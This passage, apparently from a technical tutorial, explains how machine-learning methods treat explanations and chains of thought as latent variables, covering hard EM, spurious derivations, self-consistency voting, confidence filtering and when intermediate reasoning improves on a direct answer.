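In a review published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer suspected something like this and thought that retrieving explanations from nearby inputs was the important part of the method. The reviewer's main objection was that ELV's prediction doesn't depend on the explanation it finally shows to the user. ELV first predicts a label from the retrieved explanations, then generates a new explanation from the sentence and the predicted label, so the final explanation can change without affecting the prediction. The reviewer had expected the prediction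 to "factor through the final explanation", so that two inputs with the same explanation would always get the same label.

The reviewer added that even the retrieved explanations guarantee little, because the classifier also sees the sentence and can ignore them. It would be much better, in this view, if the classifier did not see the input. Lei and colleagues had built nearly that in 2016, with an encoder that reads only the selected words. ELV gave up this restriction, and with it the assurance that the explanation contains everything the prediction used. (Whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer is a separate question from whether averaging improves the prediction.)

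The other reviewers were more positive, and the NeurIPS meta-review called the idea new and the method sound. But the program chairs relayed one reviewer's concern that the paper had no solid measure of the quality of its explanations.

Later work kept the idea of using the label only in training. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) trains a "posterior retriever", which has a role similar to q in ELV, alongside the ordinary retriever. STaR and TRICE apply related ideas to chains of thought.

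### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The best early argument for using a single explanation comes from question answering. *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks where the training data include the answer but not how to find it. One question asks how many yards longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The correct calculation is 40 − 36 = 4. But the accompanying article also contains the numbers 41, 37, 10 and 6, so 41 − 37 and 10 − 6 are spurious derivations, which give the right answer by accident.

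The latent variable here is the derivation, which may be a calculation, a passage of text or a database query. Each derivation leads to exactly one answer, so p(y|x,z) is always 0 or 1. The marginal likelihood is then the total probability of all the derivations that produce the correct answer. Min and colleagues compared two losses, where Z is the set of those derivations, listed before training begins:

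marginal likelihood: −ln Σ_{z in Z} p(z|x)

hard EM: −ln max_{z in Z} p(z|x)

At each update, hard EM finds the derivation in Z with the highest probability under the current model and trains the model on it as if it were correct. In ELV's bound, this corresponds to putting all of q on one explanation, as in the last row of the kettle table.

They object to the marginal likelihood because it scores any division of probability within Z equally well. A model that gives 40 − 36 and 41 − 37 a probability of 0.45 each has the same loss as one that gives 0.90 to the correct calculation. They also point out that their models predict from the single most probable derivation, so training on a sum doesn't match how the models will be used.

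Hard EM did better on every task. The scores below are test results, except for DROP, where they come from the development set.

| Task | Average size of Z | Marginal likelihood | Hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.7 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.3 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| TriviaQA, open | 6.7 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Natural Questions, open | 1.8 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| DROP, numerical answers, with BERT | 8.2 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
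| DROP, numerical answers, with QANet | 8.2 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| WikiSQL | 346.1 | 70.5 | 83.9 |

In the "open" versions, the system has to find its own documents, and in WikiSQL it has to produce database queries. Hard EM was also less sensitive to noise than marginal likelihood. On NarrativeQA, adding poorly matching passages raised the average size of Z from 4.3 to 7.1 and lowered the score by 4.9 points with marginal likelihood, but by only 0.8 with hard EM.

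These differences are large, but hard EM doesn't directly identify the correct derivation. It could just as easily give 41 − 37 a probability of 0.90 as 40 − 36. It only trains the model to favor one derivation, which helps when something else favors the correct one. In samples of 50 development examples, Min and colleagues found that 92% of the correct answers on DROP and 98% on NarrativeQA came from the right derivation.

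In five of the seven rows, the method also mixed in some updates on the marginal likelihood, which helped. An older version of hard EM on WikiSQL searched for queries during training instead of listing them in advance. It scored 70.2 on the development set, slightly below the 70.7 for marginal likelihood with the same kind of search. Listing the queries in advance and choosing a single one to train on seem to have worked well only in combination.

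### Two opposite remedies

*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) had analyzed spurious derivations two years earlier and recommended nearly the opposite. The task was to turn instructions into small programs. In one example, a man in a yellow hat must move to just left of a woman in blue. A correct program finds the man by his hat, but a shorter, spurious one moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 and happens to produce the same final scene. On average, each training example had at least 1,600 programs that reached the right result, and almost all were spurious.

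Training on the marginal likelihood gives each successful program a weight equal to its posterior probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight. Training then makes it even more probable, and the correct program may never become as probable. Short programs have a large advantage early in training because an untrained model needs fewer lucky choices to write one.

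Guu and colleagues proposed raising each posterior probability to a power β and rescaling:

weight of z = p(z|x,y)^β / Σ_z' p(z'|x,y)^β

Setting β = 1 gives the same weighting as the marginal likelihood. With β = 0, every successful program gets the same weight, however low its probability under the model. As β grows without limit, all the weight goes to the most probable program, which is hard EM.

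On sequences of five instructions, equal weights raised accuracy from 33.5% to 42.4% in Scene, the domain with hats and shirts, but lowered it in the other two domains, from 48.3% to 46.3% in Alchemy and from 34.3% to 23.5% in Tangrams. In one training example from Scene, a model trained on the marginal likelihood with ordinary search gave a single spurious program a probability of 0.887. With equal weights and a more random search, the most probable program was correct, but its probability was only 0.122.

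Whether to concentrate on one derivation therefore seems to depend on how good the model's first guesses are. Guu and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the derivations favored early on were mostly short ones that reached the right answer by chance, and concentrating on them would probably have been a mistake. Most of Min and colleagues' models started from BERT, which had already learned a lot about language. On DROP, hard EM scored 13.1 points higher than marginal likelihood with BERT but only 1.2 points higher with QANet, an older design. This fits the explanation, though BERT and QANet also differ in other ways.

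Repetition across examples also favors correct derivations. Guu and colleagues note that many instructions mention a yellow hat, and the correct program always looks for one. The spurious programs follow no consistent pattern, so their effects on the model may cancel out.

### Which alternatives deserve a place in the sum

Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter*, compared summing (marginal likelihood) with taking the maximum (hard EM) more broadly, in both training and prediction. Their tasks required finding the answer in a document that often mentions it several times. Hard EM again did better in Min and colleagues' setup, which scores each paragraph separately. Marginal likelihood did better when all the passages in a document were scored against one another. It also did better whenever the model learned the start and end of the answer separately, which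 gave the best results overall.

Whether it helped to add up the probabilities of all mentions of an answer at prediction time depended on the data. With separately scored paragraphs, this raised F1 on TriviaQA from 71.9 to 73.0 but lowered the score on NarrativeQA from 59.2 to 57.8. Cheng and colleagues think this is because TriviaQA documents often contain several passages that support the answer. In one example, two of the three mentions of "Joan Rivers" support it as the answer, so counting both is right. NarrativeQA rarely has more than one relevant mention, and adding up the rest favors words that are merely frequent.

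A derivation is spurious if it gives the right answer only because of a coincidence in the example. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) used fictitious tables to filter out spurious queries for questions about tables. People answered the questions again using the invented facts, and any query that no longer gave the right answer was discarded. This removed 92.1% of the spurious queries. For example, a WikiSQL question used by Min and colleagues asks which guard played for Toronto in 1996–97. One spurious query returns the alphabetically first guard in the table, who happens to be the correct answer, John Long. Adding a guard named Adams from another season would make that query return the wrong answer without affecting the correct query.

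The same test applies to text classification. Suppose a model labels the kettle message a complaint because it mentions a wedding. The label may be right, but the reason would no longer support it if the customer wrote that the kettle came two weeks before the wedding. The late present and the friendly confirmation, however, would each justify its own label if it were true, and we can't tell from the message which one is. Both are legitimate alternatives, so removing either would make the prediction overconfident.

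Spurious derivations are mainly a problem during training, because training keeps any of the thousands of wrong programs that happen to produce the known answer. At prediction time there is no known answer to match, so wrong derivations often lead to different answers and add little to the probability of any one answer. They can still cause errors when they share a bias, as with the frequent words in NarrativeQA.

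## Averaging and voting over sampled chains of thought

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds a prediction method on the hypothesis that when a model solves the same problem several times, its mistakes often lead to different answers, while correct derivations all reach the same one. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far the cyclist travelled between the stops. When the model always picked the most probable next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled chains of thought reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

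Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples with reasoning, followed by the new question.
2. Sample N chains of thought independently, each ending in an answer y_i.
3. Ignore the chains and return the most frequent answer.

As a formula, with 1[...] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

ŷ = argmax_y Σ_i 1[y_i = y]

Each sampled label is a draw from the marginal distribution, so a label's share of the votes is a Monte Carlo estimate of its marginal probability, and the label with the most votes is an estimate of the most probable label. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) also describes the method as estimating the mode of the model's answer distribution. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text.

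For a label with marginal probability p, the standard error of its vote share over N samples is √(p(1−p)/N). At p = 0.5, this is about 0.22 with five samples and 0.08 with 40, so even with 40 samples, a label with 55% of the votes could easily have a marginal probability below one half. For their largest model, Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 from the 40 most probable tokens, so their votes estimate the most probable label under a somewhat narrower distribution than the model's own.

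### The experiments of 2022

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per question, repeated this ten times, and compared the vote with a single greedy chain, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 |
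| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Gains on commonsense questions were smaller. PaLM-540B improved from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA and from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA. Five or ten chains usually gave most of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain and answer. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 74.4% with plain votes and only 59.9% with these weights. Accuracy fell because sampling already produces probable chains more often, so multiplying by their probability counts it twice. The weighted total for a label is proportional to the sum of the squared joint probabilities, and a few short, probable chains dominate it. When they corrected the weights for length, by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, accuracy returned to 74.1%. But the corrected weights were nearly the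 same for every chain, so this was almost a plain vote.

Later that year, the same group generalized the method in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which compares three ways of getting varied explanations. The first is self-consistency. The other two change the prompt for each run, either by shuffling the worked examples or by replacing a human-written explanation in them with one from the model. All three vote over 40 outputs, and they performed about equally well as long as the chains themselves were sampled. With shuffled examples, PaLM-540B scored 59.6% on GSM8K when it wrote each chain greedily and 75.4% when it sampled.

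The paper also covers ordinary text classification, where the results are less favorable.

| Task (PaLM-540B) | Direct answer | One greedy chain | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, entailment | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE, entailment | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| MNLI (matched), entailment | 82.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 94.6 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 |

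Generating one explanation before answering did worse than answering directly on all five tasks. Voting over many explanations did better than using one on every task, but answering directly was still best on the last three. Wang and colleagues conjecture that similar questions and answers were common in the model's training text, so simple recall worked well. Voting is justified in a classifier only if it beats both a single explanation and a direct answer.

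### Counting, averaging and weighting

A vote keeps only the final label from each chain. If the label probabilities are available, there are two alternatives.

| Procedure | Score for label y | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | (1/N) Σ_i 1[y_i = y] | Accuracy |
| Averaging probabilities | (1/N) Σ_i p(y\|x,z_i) | Log loss and squared error, and also accuracy |
| Weighting explanations | Σ_i w_i p(y\|x,z_i) / Σ_i w_i | Accuracy, if the weights w_i reflect which explanations are correct |

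Averaging label probabilities is more precise than counting sampled labels because it avoids the randomness of drawing each label. For the kettle message, a single sampled label has a variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, while the label probability after a sampled explanation has a variance of 0.0975. Counting therefore needs about two and a half times as many samples for the same precision. With 40 samples, the standard error is 0.08 for counting and 0.05 for averaging.

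Raw vote shares are also risky under log loss, which is infinite if the correct label receives no votes. A label with a marginal probability of 0.05 receives no votes in 40 samples about 13% of the time.

Counting answers and averaging their probabilities give the same result when each chain determines its answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The paper measures the gap in log-probability between the letter the model chose and the next best one. Even for chains that disagreed with the most common answer, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. In practice, then, the chain determines the answer, as in the extreme case of Phan and colleagues.

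Forecasting is a case where the user wants a probability and a vote throws it away. Suppose a model considers five times whether a bill will pass by June, and the five chains end in probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.60. A vote returns "no" by four to one, which is of little use to a company deciding how much to spend on preparing for the law. The average is 0.30. Some forecasting systems do this over many runs. By the decomposition for squared error, the average has an error 0.025 lower than that of a randomly chosen run, whether or not the bill passes. But if all five runs relied on the same outdated news story, the average is outdated too. (Here the model states its probability in the text, instead of supplying it through token probabilities. The same choice comes up when predicting a human label distribution.)

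Yu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation-aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-context Learning*, compared all these options on seven language-understanding tasks, with nine sampled explanations per text. For the weights, they asked the same model whether each explanation could help answer the question, and used the probability of "yes". The prompt included examples of good and bad explanations. The bad ones were the model's own explanations that had led to a wrong label on a text whose label was known.

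| Procedure (average accuracy) | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | 69.21 | 82.19 | 49.77 |
| Counting with weights | 70.73 | 83.18 | 49.91 |
| Averaging probabilities | 71.37 | 83.79 | 52.81 |
| Averaging with weights | 71.92 | 84.40 | 53.28 |

Averaging helped more than weighting for all three models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in the last step, when the model samples a label. In 10% to 15% of cases, the sampled label was not the label to which the model assigned the highest probability after that explanation. On e-SNLI, PaLM 2-S scored 68.68% when they counted sampled labels, 73.20% when they counted the most probable label after each explanation, and 73.84% when they averaged the probabilities. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from removing the randomness in sampling the label.

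Weighting each explanation by a quality score changes what the procedure estimates, because it in effect replaces p(z|x) with a different distribution over explanations. This could correct a model that writes a familiar but wrong explanation too often, but it could also do harm if the score rewards explanations that merely sound good. Yu and colleagues report accuracy, which doesn't show whether the weighted probabilities are better calibrated, so anyone who needs probabilities should check calibration on labeled data first. The method also needs access to token probabilities and two extra passes through the model per explanation, one for the label probabilities and one for the weight.

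### Sampling noise and shared errors

With two labels and an odd number of votes, the probability that the majority is correct follows from the binomial distribution, where p is the marginal probability of the correct label:

A(N, p) = Σ_{k > N/2} C(N,k) p^k (1−p)^(N−k)

Here C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of N. For five votes and p = 0.60, the terms for three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to an accuracy of 0.68. If the correct label has probability 0.40, taking five votes lowers accuracy to 0.32.

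| Votes | Correct label has probability 0.60 | Correct label has probability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With two labels, voting helps only when p is above one half. *SLM-MUX* (2025) uses this formula to argue for that condition in general, but it is too strict when there are more labels. On an open-ended question, for example, a correct answer with a probability of 0.30 can win the vote if no wrong answer has a probability above 0.10. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses a more general measure, the vote margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If the margin is positive, the error of the vote shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. Voting reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't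 correct an error that most of the chains share, so if the margin is negative, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Suppose there are four multiple-choice questions. On the first, the correct answer has probability 0.50 and is the most probable. On each of the other three, it has probability 0.10 and a wrong answer is the most probable. A single chain is right 20% of the time on average. A vote over very many chains gets only the first question right, which raises the average to 25% but lowers accuracy on the other three from 10% to almost zero.

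Bahuguna found this pattern on GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 samples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so much of the accuracy lost on those questions probably came from lucky guesses. Agreement among the samples was also a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. A user who treated a 95% vote share as a 95% chance of being right would greatly overestimate the accuracy of these models.

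### What voting adds for reasoning models

The models of 2022 made many careless mistakes, which voting is good at removing. For models trained to write long chains of thought, the benefit depends on how many errors are left. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on mathematics competitions with votes over 512 chains. The last column gives results for a filtered vote, which keeps only the 10% of chains with the highest confidence near their end.

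| Model and test | One chain | Vote over 512 | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0 | 93.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Plain voting added between 5 and 15 points in these cases but required much more computation. Fu and colleagues report that raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens.

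Sampling more chains helps much less on easier tests. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with one chain. It scored 99.2% with three chains and 99.6% with fifteen, which used about fifteen times as many tokens as one. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 chains added 0.4 points on HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several facts. That gain is one question out of the 250 tested. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 chains, but Loo had a second model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this decline may not apply to ordinary voting.

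It is hard to tell from such comparisons whether reasoning itself makes voting less useful, because reasoning models differ from older ones in many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. He sampled eight answers per question on five benchmarks and computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

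Reasoning had two effects on voting that roughly cancelled out. It made wrong answers coincide more often, which makes them harder to outvote, but it also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 0.369 to 0.136 on average. In a wider comparison of eight models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but it eliminated about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. The single-chain error rate is therefore a reasonable first guide to whether voting is worth the extra samples.

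### Confidence weights and filters

Fu and colleagues try to get better answers from the same chains with a filtered vote. At each token, they take the average log-probability of the few most probable next tokens and reverse its sign. This number is large when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens in the average then have tiny probabilities. They average it over the chain's last 2,048 tokens to get a confidence score, which can be used to weight the chain's vote, to filter out low-scoring chains, or both.

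Weighting by the average confidence of the whole chain changed the results of 512-chain votes by at most 0.4 points. The big differences in the table came from filtering, which added 14 points for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same test by 4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models assigning high confidence to wrong answers, and suggest keeping the top 90% of chains as a safer choice.

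Later studies support this doubt about weights. Althoubi tried seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer token was a sign of a correct answer when the model answered without reasoning, but of a wrong answer when it used reasoning. Althoubi did not test filters, but *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did, with 128 chains per question. It found that methods like those of Fu and colleagues barely changed the vote unless they discarded 90% of the chains, while its own learned score brought modest but consistent gains.

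Filters work particularly poorly on ambiguous texts. If a filter kept only the wedding-present explanation of the kettle message because the model wrote it most fluently, the prediction would go back to 0.90.

### When to stop sampling

Many questions don't need 40 chains. If the first few answers all agree, the rest are unlikely to change the result. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains how Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 method, decides when to stop sampling. Let v₁ and v₂ be the number of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. Under a uniform prior, the leader's true share of the votes between these two has a Beta(v₁+1, v₂+1) posterior distribution. Sampling stops once the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, four unanimous votes are enough, since the probability is then 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. With one dissenting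 vote, the leader needs six. Loo cites up to 7.9 times fewer samples for this method, with a loss of accuracy below 0.1%.

A simpler rule, which *BARS* (2026) defines precisely, stops sampling once a fixed number of consecutive answers are identical. Fu and colleagues combined stopping with their filter. After 16 complete chains, their system cuts off any chain whose confidence drops too low, and it stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this reduced token use from 323 million to 49 million, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

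These rules are fast partly because they offer no strict guarantee. They check the votes after every sample, and each check is another chance to be misled by a lead that arose by luck. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that accounts for the repeated checks. With an error rate of 5%, it cannot stop before the 53rd sample, even if every answer is the same. The study's budget was 20 samples per question, so the rule would have saved no samples. *CITE* (2026) covers other guarantees that hold whenever sampling stops, but they concern which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong.

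Early stopping also works better for choosing a label than for estimating its probability. If a label has a marginal probability of 0.80, it gets all of the first four votes 41% of the time. Stopping there identifies the right label, but the 100% vote share overstates its probability.

### Correct answers in the minority

When a vote fails, the correct answer is sometimes among the samples anyway. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was correct in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared at least once in 87.7%. So a perfect selector could have repaired 43% of the wrong votes. For the other 57% there was nothing correct to select. (In binary classification the correct label is always one of two candidates, so the whole difficulty lies in choosing.)

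One way to choose an answer is to train a model to do it. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train AggLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to read a set of candidate solutions and write a final one. The training data mixed easy sets with hard ones, in which the most common answer was wrong. On four mathematics benchmarks, AggLM beat both majority voting and the same model without this training by three to seven points. It also worked on solutions from models stronger than the one that produced its training data. However, it outputs a single answer without the label distribution that averaging gives.

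Ma and Zhang instead collected eight additional responses and replaced the original vote only if enough of these agreed on a different answer. More chains from the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when the rule required seven of the eight to agree. But when the model wrote eight programs to solve the problem and at least six returned the same new answer, switching to it corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. A program can avoid a calculation error that the written chains share, although it will still fail if the model has misunderstood the problem.

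Additional responses from a more accurate model corrected up to 9.04 errors per 100 cases. But when the original votes came from the weakest of the three models, combining its 16 chains with eight responses from either stronger model was less accurate than a vote over those eight responses alone.

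## When intermediate steps improve on a direct answer

If a language model's probabilities were exactly right for every text, its direct answer for the kettle message, with no explanation written first, would give "complaint" a probability of 0.60, the same as the marginal prediction. This follows from the law of total probability, which makes the sum over explanations equal the direct probability whenever all the probabilities are consistent. Averaging over written explanations would give the same 0.60 but take more computation, and using only one explanation would add variance. So explanations can improve a prediction only where the direct answer is wrong. Real models give wrong direct answers for at least two reasons. Their training text may never have shown the input and the label together, and a direct answer allows only a fixed amount of computation.

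### A chain of three facts

Prystawski and colleagues studied the first reason. One of their examples is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital but usually doesn't describe its weather, while the page on Paris does. A model trained on both pages may never have seen France and the climate of Paris mentioned together. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two links it has learned well, one between France and Paris and one between Paris and its climate.

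A version with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Let A be a strike at a port, B a late parcel and C a complaint from the customer. There is a strike half of the time. A parcel is late with probability 0.80 during a strike and 0.20 otherwise, and the customer complains with probability 0.90 if it is late and 0.10 if it is on time. The strike affects complaints only through the delay, so the probability of a complaint during a strike is:

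P(C|A) = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74

Suppose the training text mentions strikes with delays, and delays with complaints, but never strikes with complaints. The model's direct answer might then be the base rate of complaints, which is 0.50. It can still learn the two links, perhaps imperfectly, say as 0.77 instead of 0.80 and 0.86 instead of 0.90, with the opposite cases at 0.23 and 0.14. Summing over whether there is a delay gives 0.77 × 0.86 + 0.23 × 0.14 = 0.694, which is much closer to the truth.

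| Method | Estimate | Expected squared distance from 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.50 | 0.058 |
| One sampled value of B | 0.86 or 0.14 | 0.094 |
| Average over two samples | varies | 0.048 |
| Average over ten samples | varies | 0.011 |
| Exact sum over B | 0.694 | 0.002 |

Reasoning through a single sampled value of B gives worse predictions here than answering directly. The intermediate step removes most of the bias but adds variance, and it takes an average over at least two samples to improve on the direct answer.

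### The reasoning gap

Prystawski and colleagues proved a general result for chains of any length, in which each training example shows only two neighboring variables. Their learner chooses the distribution q that minimizes

R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q)

where p is the distribution of the training text, u is the uniform distribution, and H is the cross-entropy, which is the average log loss of q on data from the first distribution. The first term rewards fitting the text, and the second pulls every probability towards uniform.

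For two neighbors, the best q is a mixture of the true conditional probability and the uniform one. For two variables that never appear together, only the second term matters, so the direct answer is simply 1/k, where k is the number of possible values. If the model instead works through the variables in between, its estimate has the expected value

λ × (true probability) + (1 − λ)/k

where λ is between 0 and 1. Its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct answer, and this difference is the reasoning gap. In the strike example, each link gives the truth a weight of 0.9, so λ is 0.81 and only 3.6% of the squared bias remains. Ten such links would bring λ down to 0.35, so the advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer.

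The proof assumes a kind of symmetry in the true probabilities, which the strike example has. It also covers only bias, the error that would remain after averaging over unlimited samples, so it gives no guarantee for a single chain.

### What small language models learned

To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues used Bayesian networks, sets of variables joined by arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Each network had 100 binary variables and 100 arrows. They picked ten networks in which some distant variables were strongly related, and held out 25 such pairs in each, so that no training sample contained both variables of a held-out pair.

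For each network, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples made up of lines such as "X42=1". Each local sample contained a randomly chosen variable and others within a few arrows of it, with some left out at random. In one control condition, the samples contained almost all the variables. In the other, the samples contained clusters taken from the map of a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little to do with each other.

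The group then compared three ways of estimating a target variable from an observed one:

1. Direct prediction reads off the model's probability for the target immediately.
2. Scaffolded generation gives the model the names of the relevant intermediate variables, in order. The model samples their values and then predicts the target.
3. Free generation lets the model choose which variables to write, until it reaches the target.

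The second and third methods treat the intermediate values as the explanation. They average the target's probability over ten samples of these values, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of a marginal prediction.

After training on local clusters, free and scaffolded generation both had clearly lower errors on the held-out pairs than direct prediction. Writing the values of irrelevant variables didn't help. Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, although in 30% of cases the variables it generated did not fully account for the connection between the observed variable and the target. When the training samples were nearly complete, free generation had no substantial advantage over direct prediction, and training on the wrong clusters provided no reliable links to follow.

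The next table shows mean squared distances for direct prediction. The two figures for each kind of cluster come from two ways of choosing the cluster's size.

| Training samples | Pairs seen together: distance from the true probability | Held-out pairs: distance from the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Local clusters | 0.004 and 0.003 | 0.115 and 0.116 |
| Almost all variables | 0.013 | 0.086 |
| Wrong clusters | 0.052 and 0.056 | 0.029 and 0.022 |

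When a model had often seen two variables together in local clusters, its direct answer was almost perfect and it had no need for intermediate steps. When it had learned little about how they were related, its direct answer was close to the target's base rate. This is clearest for the wrong clusters. After training on local clusters, direct answers for held-out pairs were still far from the base rate, so the complete fallback in the strike example is an exaggeration. (The theorem predicts a fallback to uniform probabilities, and Prystawski and colleagues leave the preference for base rates unexplained.)

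As in the strike example, the result depended on the number of samples. Scaffolded and free generation had higher errors than direct prediction with one or two samples, but lower errors with more than three. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from averaging over explanations.

Training on local samples also required less data. In a further comparison with no held-out pairs, free generation after about 200 million tokens of local samples did as well as direct prediction after about 650 million tokens of samples with all the variables.

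### Which language tasks benefit

For real questions, we don't know which facts appeared together in training, so the evidence is less direct. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain of thought and direct answering from 110 papers.

| Type of task | Average gain from chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
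| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other types | 0.7 |

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 data sets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, but most questions about common sense, language understanding and reading showed little or no gain. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

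Locality can explain much of this. Few texts contain a particular long multiplication next to its result, but many contain the single-digit products it requires. A commonsense question and its answer are more likely to have appeared together. Locality can also explain an exception, StrategyQA, where chain of thought significantly helped 10 of the 14 models. This benchmark has questions like whether Aristotle used a laptop. Texts about Aristotle seldom discuss laptops, but the dates of both are easy to find separately.

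Limited computation would also explain the gains in mathematics, and another experiment by Sprague and colleagues supports that explanation. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then compared three ways of getting the answer from the plan. Answering directly from the plan gave only a small part of the usual benefit. Working through it step by step helped much more, and running it in a Python interpreter or a logic solver was usually better still. The written steps therefore seem to help mainly by carrying out the calculation.

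*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task with a known correct posterior. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After three reds from one button and no other evidence, the probability that it is biased is 1.8³/(1.8³ + 3), or 0.66.

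All the evidence is in the conversation, so reasoning can help only by improving how the model uses it. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that chains of thought help most with working through a calculation, and extends it to models trained to reason at length.

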